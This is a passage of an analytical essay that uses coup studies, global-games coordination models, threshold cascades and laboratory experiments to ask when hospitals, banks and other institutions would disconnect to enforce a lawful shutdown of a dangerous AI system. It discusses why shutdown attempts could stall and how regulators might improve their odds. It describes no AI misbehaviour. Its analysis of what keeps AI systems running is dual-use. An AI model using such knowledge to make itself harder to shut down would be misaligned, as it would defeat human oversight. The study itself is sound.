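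The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though, according to Rabinowitz, all the high-level officers supported it. The plotters, a group of senior officials, moved against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. In Singh's explanation, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old generals without support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers, and the plotters began to hesitate. They were almost certain that their troops would not obey, so they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

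The side with more force gave up without using it, which is a serious problem for the battle account but less of one for the election account. If the troops would have refused to attack the parliament, the plotters had judged their soldiers' loyalties correctly, and misinformation may only have confirmed what was already true. The case also shows that top military leaders can lose the advantage of their rank if people stop believing that others will follow them.

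Hugo Chávez's 1992 attempt to overthrow the Venezuelan government had widespread support. Rabinowitz writes in The Strategy Bridge that Singh attributes its failure to a garbled message. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) instead cites it as an example of incoherent execution or tactical blunders, which is closer to the view of coups as battles. This case alone cannot show which explanation is right, because plotters who bungle their operation are likely to bungle their message too.

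Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is harder to explain with Singh's theory, because the plotters did much of what Singh says plotters should do. Turkish officers had experience to draw on. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, count six earlier military interventions since 1950, four of them successful. In 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster TRT, the news channel CNN Türk and the newspaper Hürriyet. A CNN Türk journalist wrote in Informed Comment (2017) that the plotters wrongly thought a declaration on state television would be enough to quell opposition.

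But the plotters had not captured President Erdoğan or the prime minister. As CFR's *Turkey Has Had Lots of Coups* recounts, Erdoğan made a video call that CNN Türk broadcast, and supporters came out into the streets. Several top generals told television channels that they opposed the coup, according to BOOM's *Turkey struggles to make sense of a surreal failed coup d'état*, and opposition party leaders condemned it too. Police in the major cities resisted, and people organised through Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp and surrounded the plotters' tanks.

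Singh told On the Media that the plotters had made basic mistakes. They did not shut down CNN Türk until after Erdoğan had appeared on it. A newscaster read their anonymous statement, so viewers could not tell whether any important commander had risked his career on the coup. Air force attacks in Ankara also made the plotters look weak, since Turkey's earlier coups had been almost bloodless.

Orbach, by contrast, argues that in a country with so many channels, a single broadcast can hardly convince people that a coup has succeeded, so Singh's emphasis on the broadcast seems dated. He also thinks the Turkish case should make Singh reconsider the claim that street protests do not matter. *July 15 Revisited*, published by the think tank SETA, reports Koçak's view that the plotters' chain of command broke down but that their greatest failure was a lack of support in society. Larger parts of the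 public and the political class had backed the military in 1960 and 1971. SETA leans towards the government and has its own reasons to emphasise popular resistance, though several of the other accounts also describe it.

Much of this evidence fits more than one explanation. When generals telephoned the television channels, they showed that they opposed the coup, and they also gave every other officer a reason to expect it to fail. Singh's theory can therefore explain what happened, but perhaps too easily, because if every broadcast that fails counts as a bad one, no failure could count against it. In a fairer test, researchers would rate the plotters' messages without knowing who won, then check whether coups with better messages succeeded more often.

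### Loyalty and legitimacy

Rabinowitz accepts that coordination matters but doubts that messaging matters most. In Ghana in 1967, plotters gained control of the messaging and caused enough confusion to discourage high-level officers from opposing them. Singh counts this as support for the theory, since the coup came close to succeeding. But it failed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters, and Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

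Legitimacy might also determine whether plotters can send a convincing message. Soldiers may let plotters into the radio station, and believe what they broadcast, because the soldiers have already lost respect for the government. If the government is popular, any claim of victory may be hard to believe. Rabinowitz suggests this may be why several coups against Ghana's leader Jerry Rawlings failed in the early years of his junta. Singh does not examine those cases.

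Orbach makes a similar point with two coups from before 1950, when Singh's data begin. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take power. For some hours, many other officers believed assurances that the whole army had joined them. Both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive. The plotters failed to take the radio stations, and once Joseph Goebbels announced that Hitler had survived, even their supporters began to desert. The plotters kept insisting that the army was behind them, but nobody could believe it any longer.

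In February 1936, junior officers and more than a thousand soldiers under their command occupied parts of central Tokyo. The army's leaders were divided at first, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join the rebels. Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to suppress them and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself if the generals did not act. Most officers regarded the emperor's authority as divine, so no one of importance could keep supporting the coup, and it ended within days. Orbach takes this as evidence against Singh's claims that ideology does not matter and that civilians have little influence.

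These examples are consistent with the coordination account. Each officer could infer from an order by the emperor what the others would do, much as officers could from the Spanish king's broadcast in 1981. They could do this only because they already shared a belief in the emperor's authority. The same order from a stranger over the same radio would have changed nothing. Legitimacy can therefore be one reason people expect others to follow an order. This suggests that an announcement from a regulator that hospitals and banks already trust would do more to coordinate a shutdown than a better-worded one from a body they do not trust.

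Popular support is also associated with success in a larger dataset. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) fit a coordination model to the Cline Center's records for 1950 to 2021. They divide years with coup activity by breadth of participation. Coups with popular backing succeeded in 71 of 82 cases (87 per cent), and an intermediate group succeeded in 305 of 559 (55 per cent). None of the 198 narrow, conspiratorial coups succeeded. We can probably learn little from that last figure, because these cases appear to be plots that the Cline Center lists as conspiracies, and it would have listed a successful conspiracy in another category.

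The 87 per cent figure is consistent with both the election account and Singh's. People may have joined these coups because they agreed with them or because they saw that the coups were succeeding, and a count of participants made afterwards is not enough to tell which.

Singh's choice of cases is another reason for caution. Seven of the eight detailed studies come from one country, and Orbach wonders whether they reflect conditions in Africa more than coups in general. Anderson argues that researchers have to consider the social setting first. Officers will think differently in a country where bloodless coups are routine than in one like Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with a long tradition of elected government.

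The interviews also have a weakness. An officer who backed the winner out of conviction or ambition might later say that he wanted to avoid bloodshed. Singh told Democracy Paradox about plotters who said convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. He later learned that they had been plotting, or at least considering a coup, for years before that. He could not establish their motives from interviews of about six hours and conversations with people who knew them.

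### Plotters choose their moment

The success rates in the table cover only coups that were attempted. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), an economics working paper, argues that plotters wait, then act as soon as their chances are good enough to justify the risk of execution. The share of coups that succeed therefore reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward, and is weak evidence of how strong the governments are.

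Suppose that plotters would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure. A coup is then worth attempting once its chance of success reaches one-half. If they would lose three times as much from failure as they would gain from success, the chance must reach three-quarters. If every group acted as soon as it reached its threshold, half of the attempts would succeed in the first case and three-quarters in the second. These rates would be the same under strong and weak governments, but strong governments would face fewer attempts.

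Capozza's argument can explain why the success rate has stayed near one-half while attempts have become much rarer. Brooke Gladstone of On the Media, citing Powell and Thyne, reports roughly twelve attempts a year in the 1960s and at most three by 2016. Baker and colleagues also find fewer attempts over time and a fairly stable success rate. If governments had become harder to overthrow and plotters had kept attacking as before, a larger share of coups should have failed. If plotters instead wait for good odds, they would make fewer attempts, and the success rate could stay about the same.

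Baker and colleagues explain the decline differently. In their model, plotters attempt a coup whenever they expect to benefit from overthrowing the government, and the government's strength affects only whether they succeed. They estimate that the expected benefits are lower in richer, faster-growing and more democratic countries and under longer-lasting regimes. Capozza's plotters also consider their chances of success before they start. *Coups and regimes* similarly argues that nobody would attempt a coup without some assurance of success. This view seems more realistic for people who risk execution, and it implies that the success rate is a poor measure of how vulnerable governments are.

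The difference in success rates between ranks could also come partly from this kind of selection. Elite officers have power and comfortable positions to lose, so they may wait for better odds than a frustrated captain would. They would then succeed more often even if they were no better at persuading other officers. Albrecht and colleagues take the difference as a sign that elite officers are better at coordinating, and both explanations may be partly right. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know about the coups that elite officers considered and decided against.

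Few such plots leave a record. Orbach describes two by the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of middle-ranking Japanese officers in the early 1930s. The officers backed off when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. Lists of coup attempts leave out plots like these, although they may be the clearest examples of failed coordination.

Plotters cannot always wait for better conditions. According to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*, the Turkish government was about to issue arrest warrants in July 2016 for soldiers accused of belonging to the Gülenist movement. The plotters acted when they did because they expected to be in custody by morning. Doing nothing had become almost as dangerous as failing, so a coup was worth attempting even at poor odds. Some of the mistakes Singh identifies may have come from this haste.

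Because of selection, the fact that half of coups succeed does not mean that shutting down an AI system would have an even chance. Regulators who discover a dangerous fault may have to act at once, like the Turkish plotters, whether or not the hospitals and banks are ready. In other cases they could wait until most institutions had agreed to stop using the system, and their odds would then be much better than one-half. People who call for a lawful shutdown also risk far less than people who attempt a coup. By Capozza's reasoning they should be willing to try at lower odds, so a larger share of their attempts would fail.

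Repeated failures to shut down an AI system could make later attempts harder if institutions reason as Singh's officers do. A bank that had seen three calls to disconnect fail would probably expect the fourth to fail too. Rabinowitz doubts that past failures influence soldiers this much, because a respected new leader can blame those failures on incompetent earlier plotters. A regulator with a better record than the people who made the earlier calls might overcome their failures in the same way.

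Capozza also describes how the winners of a coup purge the losers, which gives undecided officers a strong reason to join early instead of letting others take the risk. Hospitals and banks would mostly lack this pressure. A hospital would not be purged for disconnecting a month after a bank, so it could wait to see how others fared. If most institutions did the same, a shutdown might stall at a stage where a coup would already have gained support.

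## A model of institutions deciding whether to disconnect

A hospital that waits to see how others fare might disconnect from an AI system that then keeps running, or it might still be connected when the system stops. How confident it needs to be before disconnecting depends on which mistake would harm it more. A small model makes this relationship exact, but it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented.

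### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose many institutions decide at the same time whether to disconnect, without seeing each other's choices. The shutdown succeeds if enough of them disconnect.

If it fails, an institution that disconnected has given up a service that its rivals still have. Call this loss *c*. If it succeeds, everyone loses the service, so an institution that left is no worse off than the rest. One that stayed connected suffers an extra loss, *g*, because the cut-off catches it in the middle of its work or because it ignored a legal duty to leave. Leaving out whatever is the same for both choices, the losses are:

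| | Shutdown succeeds | Shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Institution disconnects** | 0 | *c* |
| **Institution stays connected** | *g* | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability of success, as the institution sees it. Disconnecting then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*c*, and staying has an expected loss of *pg*. The institution disconnects when

*pg* ≥ (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *c*/(*c* + *g*).

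The fraction *c*/(*c* + *g*) is its belief threshold, the lowest probability of success at which it would disconnect.

Suppose a hospital has no fallback, meaning no tested way to keep working without the AI system. It would lose 8 (*c*) if it disconnected and the others didn't, and 2 (*g*) if it was still connected when the system stopped, so its threshold is 8/10, or 0.8. At even odds it stays, because it expects to lose 4 by leaving and only 1 by staying. Suppose it then prepares a fallback, which cuts *c* to 2, and a new law makes it liable if it is still connected when the system stops, which raises *g* to 6. The threshold falls to 2/8, or 0.25, so the hospital would leave even if it thought the shutdown had only a 30% chance of succeeding.

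The legal duty in this example matters only if the shutdown succeeds. That seems realistic for an order that most institutions ignore, because a regulator could hardly punish them all. A fine would have a stronger effect if the hospital expected to pay it for staying connected whether or not the shutdown succeeded. With a fine of *f*, the threshold becomes (*c* − *f*)/(*c* + *g*). For the unprepared hospital, a fine of 4 halves the threshold to 0.4, and a fine of 8 reduces it to zero, so the hospital would disconnect whatever it expected the others to do.

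### Why the shared benefit of safety drops out

The table of losses leaves out the reason for the shutdown, which is that the AI system may be dangerous. If the shutdown succeeds, every institution is safer, including those that stayed connected to the end. But a hospital that is one customer among thousands has almost no effect on whether the shutdown succeeds, so the added safety doesn't change its decision to leave or stay. Models of regime change usually treat individual players this way. In *Informational Puts* (2024), for example, no single player can influence when the regime fails.

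The assumption is wrong for an institution whose choice might decide the outcome. Let *V* be what a successful shutdown is worth to the institution, after subtracting the loss of the service. Suppose that the shutdown succeeds with probability *p*₀ if the institution stays and *p*₁ if it leaves. Its gain from leaving is then

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V* + *p*₀*g* − (1 − *p*₁)*c*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *c* is still 8, *g* is still 2, and the shutdown has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding without the institution's help. If a small hospital's departure would raise that chance to 20.1 per cent, the first term is only 0.1. The hospital's total gain from leaving is about −5.9, so it stays. If a very large bank's departure would raise the chance to 50 per cent, the first term is 30 and the total is 26.4, so the bank leaves. The two institutions decide differently even though they value the shutdown equally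 and face the same losses.

A customer's size can also work against a shutdown. A large customer may value the service more than the added safety, which makes *V* negative. This gives it an extra reason to stay, because its departure might bring about the shutdown.

The stag hunt between the hospital and the bank fits this pattern. With only two institutions, each can decide the outcome. The hospital loses 3 by leaving alone and gains 1 by leaving with the bank, so it needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that the bank will leave. The gain of 1 comes from getting rid of the system. In a group of thousands, that gain would no longer affect the hospital's choice, and only a private loss such as *g* could take its place. If *g* is zero, the threshold is 1, and a hospital with any doubt about success stays connected. If staying to the end is profitable, *g* is negative and the institutions are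 in a prisoner's dilemma.

Baker and colleagues use the same arithmetic in their model of coups. People who join a successful coup receive a benefit that others do not, and people who join a failed one suffer a loss. Officers may join for a reward such as promotion, while a hospital would disconnect mainly to avoid a penalty, but the reward and the avoided penalty have the same effect on the threshold.

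### How slightly different information picks one outcome

The belief threshold shows what one institution does given its expectations. Those expectations depend partly on the critical mass, *m*, the share of institutions that must leave before the operator gives up. If an operator has 1,000 customers of equal size and needs about 600 of them to cover its costs, its critical mass is about 0.4. For an operator that is going bankrupt anyway, *m* is zero or less. For one with a backer who will pay for the system even if it has no customers, *m* is above 1, and no number of departures will make the operator give up.

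If everyone knows that *m* is 0.4, the model has two equilibria, as the stag hunt did. Either all the institutions leave or all stay. The theory of global games removes this ambiguity by assuming that nobody knows *m* exactly. Each institution has its own slightly wrong estimate and cannot see the others'. Morris and Shin's *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007) credits the idea and the name to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who showed in 1993 that a little noise of this kind leaves a single outcome in games with two players and two choices. Before that paper, Morris and Shin had extended the idea to currency crises, in which many traders decide whether to sell a currency that a central bank is defending.

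An institution that estimates *m* to be well below zero leaves whatever the others do, because it expects the operator to close anyway. An institution whose estimate is just above zero thinks that a few others probably have estimates below zero and will leave, and that a few departures will be enough to close the operator, so it leaves too. That gives institutions with slightly higher estimates a reason to leave, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from institutions that estimate *m* to be well above 1 and are certain to stay. The two chains meet at a single cutoff, and institutions leave if their estimates are below it and stay if they are above it.

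We can find the cutoff by looking at an institution whose estimate falls exactly on it. This institution doesn't know whether its error is high or low compared with everyone else's. If there are ten institutions, it is equally likely to have any rank, from the lowest estimate to the highest. Institutions with lower estimates will leave, so the share that leaves is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, call such beliefs "diffuse".

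The shutdown succeeds if the share that leaves is at least *m*. When every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 − *m*. If *m* is 0.3, for example, the chance is 0.7. At the cutoff the institution must be indifferent between leaving and staying, so this chance has to equal its belief threshold:

1 − *m* = *c*/(*c* + *g*), which gives *m* = *g*/(*c* + *g*).

As the noise shrinks toward zero, all the estimates approach the true critical mass, so nearly all of them fall on the same side of the cutoff. Almost everyone leaves if the critical mass is below *g*/(*c* + *g*), and almost no one leaves if it is above. Baker and colleagues derive the same limit for coups, with the loss from a failed coup set to 1.

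| Situation | *c* | *g* | Belief threshold | Shutdown succeeds if critical mass is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no legal duty | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Legal duty only | 8 | 6 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Fallback only | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fallback and legal duty | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Suppose an operator would close after losing 60 per cent of its customers. A fallback and a legal duty together would bring about the shutdown, but neither would be enough alone. The table does not include *V*, the value of safety. Thousands of small institutions could all want a system gone, and all know that the others do too, yet keep it running because none would lose much by staying to the end.

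Real institutions break some of the assumptions behind the formula, partly because they talk to each other. According to *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015), once players share information, it is no longer an equilibrium for each to act only on its own belief about the regime's strength. A hospital that hears a bank's estimate learns something about both the operator and the bank's likely next move. Morris and Shin note the criticism that the model gives a single outcome only if private information is precise enough compared with public information. When everyone can see the same market price or announcement, several outcomes may again be possible.

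The operator may also try to influence the estimates, since it knows its own finances best. Edmond (2018), in *Non-Laplacian beliefs in a global game with noisy signaling*, adds an informed policy-maker who sends noisy signals, and finds that players' beliefs can differ sharply from the even spread the formula depends on. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) lets the opposition answer the regime's propaganda with its own. The cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.75 are therefore less certain than the general result that a lower *c* and a higher *g* make a shutdown easier.

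Better information might not make a shutdown more likely to succeed. Baker and colleagues fitted their model to past coups and then simulated what would have happened if people had had more reliable information. The number of successful coups stayed at about 173 out of 398, but the number that attracted broad support and still failed fell from three to about one. Both results come from a simulation that assumes the model is correct, and the second involves very few coups. If the same holds for institutions, better estimates of the critical mass would mainly keep them from disconnecting when the shutdown is going to fail.

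### What a failed attempt reveals

In *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, Andrew Little (2017) models how failed coups can discourage later ones. If a regime has survived earlier attempts, it is common knowledge that the regime is fairly strong. Officers may then not rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others not to.

The global-games argument suggests why one failure can have such a lasting effect. The upward chain of reasoning starts with institutions that might leave regardless of the others, because they think the operator could be about to collapse. Suppose that unprepared institutions, with *c* at 8 and *g* at 2, fail to shut a system down. By the formula, they learn only that the critical mass is above 0.2. But because they all now know this, nobody can believe that the operator would collapse by itself, and the chain of reasoning cannot start. Everyone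 staying can then be self-sustaining again, even if the institutions later acquire fallbacks that would have been enough for a first attempt.

A failed call for a shutdown can discourage institutions from joining a later one, which gives a regulator a reason to wait until they are ready. The discouragement may not last, because the critical mass needed for a shutdown can change. If the operator has lost its main investor since the failed attempt, it is weaker than it was then, and institutions that know this have less reason to be discouraged by the failure.

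### Cascades that one institution can stop

The model so far assumes that all the institutions decide at once. In practice, some would disconnect early while others watched. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes this kind of process. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. This differs from a belief threshold, which is a probability. An institution with a good fallback would normally have a low threshold of both kinds.

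Take ten institutions, A to J, and change the threshold of just one of them:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original thresholds** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **After B becomes more cautious** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With the original thresholds, A leaves without waiting for anyone. B follows because one institution has left, C follows because two have, and so on until all ten have left. With the thresholds in the other row, only A leaves, because B and C each wait until two institutions have left and the rest wait for more. A may eventually reconnect.

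The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey of how willing institutions are to leave would find almost no difference between the two groups. To detect the difference, researchers would have to ask each institution how many others must leave before it would. A regulator with that information could restart the cascade by helping B build a fallback. Persuading J, the most reluctant institution, to leave after five departures instead of nine would have no effect.

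The position of the gap also matters. If the operator would close after losing four customers, the shutdown would succeed before the cascade reached a gap between H and I.

Granovetter's threshold model leaves out foresight. If B knew all the thresholds, it would see that disconnecting would lead C to disconnect, then D, and eventually everyone. It might then disconnect right after A despite its caution. Cascades are therefore most likely to stall when institutions don't know each other's thresholds.

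### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested the theory of global games by paying students to play them. In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001) ran 25 sessions of 15 students each in Frankfurt and Barcelona. The students repeatedly chose between a safe payoff of 20 or 50 points and a risky option that paid *Y* points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. *Y* varied between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. Everyone saw *Y* in some sessions, while in the others each student saw only a private hint that could be up to 10 points too high or too low.

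Choosing the risky option corresponds to disconnecting. The safe payoff corresponds to *c*, because a student who takes the risk loses it if too few others join. The difference between *Y* and the safe payoff corresponds to *g*, because a student who plays safe misses it when the others succeed.

Nearly all the students behaved as the theory assumes, taking the risk when *Y* or their hint was high enough and playing safe otherwise. About 92 per cent of first-time players' strategies fitted this pattern. The next table compares the predicted cutoffs with the values of *Y* above which groups usually succeeded. When *Y* was 50, for example, 8 of the 15 students had to take the risk for the group to succeed in the "more needed" version, compared with 5 in the "fewer needed" version.

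| Safe payoff and version | Predicted cutoff, private hints | Observed, private hints | Observed, everyone sees *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, fewer needed | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20, more needed | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50, fewer needed | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50, more needed | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The cutoffs moved as predicted, with groups more cautious when they had more to lose and when success took more people. The theory was fairly accurate with a safe payoff of 20, but with a safe payoff of 50 the students were much bolder than predicted. In the last row, a student who took the risk at a *Y* of 54.7 stood to gain 4.7 points or lose 50. For someone who doesn't mind risk, that makes sense only if they are at least 91 per cent confident that enough others will take the risk too.

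The students could build such confidence because they played 16 rounds and saw the results after each one. Hospitals and banks would probably get only one or two attempts at a shutdown, so they might be more cautious.

Telling everyone the true *Y* made groups slightly bolder and lowered the cutoff by about 2.5 points. It did not make the results less predictable, although the theory allows for several outcomes when everyone knows *Y*. The published version of the experiment, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), likewise reports only small differences between public and private information. The formula may therefore still be a useful rough guide when institutions share much of their information.

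A later experiment contradicts one of the theory's more detailed predictions. In *Information quality and regime change*, Helland, Iachan and colleagues had 160 students play a similar game in groups of ten and varied how noisy the private hints were. In theory, noisier hints should make people bolder, because the reward for success might be much higher than the hint suggests. The predicted cutoff was 41.4 with hints accurate to within 10 points and 37.8 with hints accurate to within 20. In the first round, the students' average cutoff instead rose from 37.1 to 42.8. The evidence for a rise is modest (a *p*-value of 0.08), with only eight groups for each kind of hint, but Helland and colleagues report that Isabel Trevino and Michal Szkup found the same reversal in a two-player game.

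Szkup and Trevino suggest that people who are less sure of the facts also become more pessimistic about each other. Helland and colleagues propose instead that most people think only one or two steps ahead, imagining what a naive player would do and responding to that rather than following the reasoning to an equilibrium. Their explanation is tentative, because to fit their data they also have to assume that the students dislike risk and make many errors. On either account, a hospital that is very unsure how many departures it takes to stop the system is likely to stay connected.

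Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues (2021) used an experiment on bank runs to test more directly whether expectations about others drive behaviour. They compared cases in which the same information about a bank's finances came as good news or as bad news. This difference affected depositors' decisions only by changing what they believed the other depositor would do. Full disclosure made runs less likely when banks were insolvent on average and more likely when they were solvent on average. Publishing an AI operator's finances could likewise help or hinder a shutdown, depending on what its customers had assumed.

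Baker and colleagues say another experiment, by Heinemann in 2024, gave only limited support to the theory's predictions. Overall, the laboratory results support the direction of the effects of *c* and *g* much better than the exact cutoffs. The participants were also students playing for small sums, who didn't have to answer to a board or protect patients.

### When expecting others to act keeps people at home

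In all these experiments, people had more reason to act when they expected more others to act. A field experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 1,200 university students before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, the students reported whether they planned to go and guessed what percentage of the other participants planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students the true figure, which was 17 per cent.

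Students who had guessed too low raised their expectations of others' turnout by about 4.5 percentage points. Their own turnout was 2.1 points lower than the 3.5 per cent among similar students who had not heard the figure. Students who had guessed too high lowered their expectations by about 9.5 points, and their own turnout rose by 6.4 points from a base of 0.9 per cent. The fall in turnout is less certain than the rise, because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The turnout figures rely on what students reported about their own attendance two weeks later, although a separate test suggested that they were willing to answer truthfully about peaceful opposition.

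Cantoni and colleagues think free riding is part of the explanation. A large march benefits everyone who wants democracy, including people who stay home, and a student who expects a big crowd may feel less needed. Consistent with this, students who cared more about others' welfare were more likely to march, even among those with similar political views. The students also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Some may also have marched partly to show their commitment, which joining a small protest does better.

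The model can account for free riding if we add one more loss. So far, an institution has lost nothing by leaving if the shutdown succeeds, because everyone loses the service anyway. But a protester gives up an afternoon whether or not the protest succeeds, and a hospital that disconnects a month before the rest loses a month of service either way. If we call this early loss *e*, the belief threshold rises to (*c* + *e*)/(*c* + *g*). If *e* is 2, the prepared hospital's threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the unprepared hospital's rises from 0.8 to 1, so it leaves only if it is certain that the shutdown will succeed. If *e* is larger than *g*, an institution too small to affect the outcome stays connected even when it is certain of success.

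The Hong Kong students were in roughly this position, since nobody would have punished them for missing a successful march. An institution's loss from disconnecting early, *e*, depends largely on how the shutdown is organised. It is close to zero if all the institutions disconnect at the same hour, but if they disconnect one at a time over several months, it may exceed anything they would lose by being last.

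Cantoni and colleagues expect free riding to be most common in protests that belong to a long-running movement and make demands on a partly democratic government. They think that in a single confrontation that will end with either the fall of a dictator or the defeat of the movement, people are more likely to join because others do. A shutdown on a fixed date looks more like the single confrontation, while an open-ended campaign for voluntary withdrawal looks more like the long-running movement. So news that most hospitals had agreed to leave would encourage a bank that faced heavy liability for staying, but a bank that faced none might decide that the shutdown could succeed without it.

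## How dependence keeps institutions connected

The model used one number, *c*, for everything an institution would lose by disconnecting and failing to shut the system down. For a real hospital, that loss has several parts, and preparation reduces some of them more than others. Besides hospitals and banks, investors, cloud companies and governments also help keep an AI system running, and they have their own reasons to go on cooperating with the operator.

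### Who keeps an AI system running

According to RTL Today, Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French research organisation CNRS, told AFP that no single person controls AI as a whole. Even a single commercial system on rented servers depends on the many parties listed in the table.

| Party | What it gains | What it would lose by leaving first | Could it stop the system alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
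| Operator | Revenue and influence | Its business, and perhaps damages to customers | Yes, on machines it controls |
| Investors | A share of the operator's growth | Money already spent and any later profit | Only if they control the board or the operator urgently needs their cash |
| Cloud providers | Rent for their servers | A large customer, and perhaps a lawsuit | Only a provider that hosts every copy |
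| Power and network companies | Payment for electricity and connections | Some revenue | Rarely, because of backup power and alternative routes |
| Governments | Tax revenue, better public services, military uses | Industry and skilled people to other countries | Within their borders, if the law allows it |
| Firms that build products on it | A product they could not make themselves | That product, until they find another supplier | No |
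| Dependent institutions | Faster or cheaper work | Output, until they find another way to work | No, except perhaps the very largest |
| The operator's staff | Pay and shares | Their jobs | No, though the engineers might if they left together |
| Individual users | Convenience | Usually little | No |

The parties with the most power to stop the system are mostly the ones that profit directly from its growth. A hospital has little power to stop it, but a software firm that builds on the system may have more than its size suggests. If 300 hospitals buy scheduling software that uses the AI system, the software firm can disconnect all 300 by changing its supplier. Some of those hospitals may not know which AI system they rely on, and a regulator who contacted only the operator's direct customers would miss the hospitals.

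### The few supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in a 2003 book, explains how leaders stay in office by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A dictator might need 50 generals and party officials out of 5,000 people who could fill those positions, while an elected president needs about half the voters.

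With so few supporters to reward, the dictator can give each of them a great deal. They also have reason to fear a successor, who will also need only 50 people and may not choose them. If the successor picked at random from the same 5,000 people, someone who helped to overthrow the dictator would have a 1 per cent chance of a place in the new coalition. If the coalition needed 2,500 people, the chance would be 50 per cent. The theory therefore predicts that supporters will be most loyal to rulers who need only a few people out of many.

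An operator also depends on a few parties that it can't easily replace, such as its main investor, its cloud provider and its home government. It has many customers too, but could manage without any one of them. A regulator who wants a shutdown could try to win over either group. The smaller group is easier to bring together, but each member's loyalty depends on what it would have left after a shutdown. A cloud provider can rent its servers to somebody else, so while computing power is scarce it might lose little by dropping one operator. An investor has more reason to keep supporting the operator, because it can't recover what the operator has already spent on training a model.

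An AI system's customers fit the theory less well than a dictator's supporters do. A general may lose everything if the next ruler leaves him out, but a rival supplier will be glad to have a hospital's business. The hospital has more to fear from a shutdown after which no other supplier takes over. A dictator's challenger can also promise supporters a share of the spoils, while a regulator who shuts down a service has no spoils to share and might have to offer institutions something else, such as money for extra staff.

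### What an institution loses by disconnecting

The most obvious loss is output. The hospital books fewer operations and the bank checks fewer payments until they find another way to do the work. How much they lose depends on what the AI system was doing. A bank can manage for a month without a program that drafts internal memos, but not without one that screens payments for fraud.

Skills take longer to lose and to recover. A clerk who scheduled operations by hand for ten years could probably do it again within weeks, but one hired after the AI system arrived has never done it. A hospital might therefore find it easy to stop using the system in the first year and very hard in the fifth, even if its use hasn't increased.

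Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. A hospital that disconnects alone can send urgent patients to a nearby hospital, but not if that hospital disconnected the same morning or the ambulance service relied on the same AI system for navigation.

Contracts keep institutions connected to the AI system in two ways. A bank may have to pay the operator until the end of a fixed term, and it may owe its clients a speed of service that it can't provide without the system. A lawful shutdown order could free the bank from much of this liability, because many legal systems excuse a party from a contract that the law has made impossible to perform. A bank that left voluntarily would usually have no such excuse.

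Finally, an institution that disconnects can lose business to rivals that stay connected, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Of these losses, only this one disappears completely if every competitor disconnects too.

If institutions all stop using the system together, none of them loses ground to competitors that still use it. But leaving together does not restore lost skills, and it makes the failure of linked systems worse. A shutdown would therefore harm institutions that had not prepared, even if every institution could count on the others to leave too.

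### A hospital's first hour, week and year

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to book appointments and disconnects it one morning. If someone has kept a copy of the day's appointments, little goes wrong in the first hour. Surgeons continue the operations they have started, and receptionists write changes on paper. Without a copy, staff have to phone wards and patients to work out who is due where.

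By the end of the first five-day week, the hospital has a backlog of 400 appointments. It used to arrange 200 a day, but its staff can manage only 120 by hand, so it falls behind by 80 a day. Managers postpone the less urgent cases, and tired staff make more mistakes.

Suppose that after four weeks the hospital has hired and trained enough clerks to arrange 220 appointments a day. The backlog has reached 1,600 by then and shrinks by 20 a day, so clearing it takes another 80 working days. If the hospital had kept enough trained staff to arrange 180 a day from the start, the backlog would have peaked at 400 and taken only 20 more working days to clear. By the end of the year, the backlog is gone in both cases, and the main remaining cost is the extra wages.

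A shutdown is harder because a hospital that disconnects suffers most in the first weeks, when it can't yet tell whether enough other institutions will disconnect too. If it gives up and reconnects after a month, it will have endured the worst disruption and gained nothing. A board that foresees this may prefer not to disconnect at all.

### How dependent institutions are now

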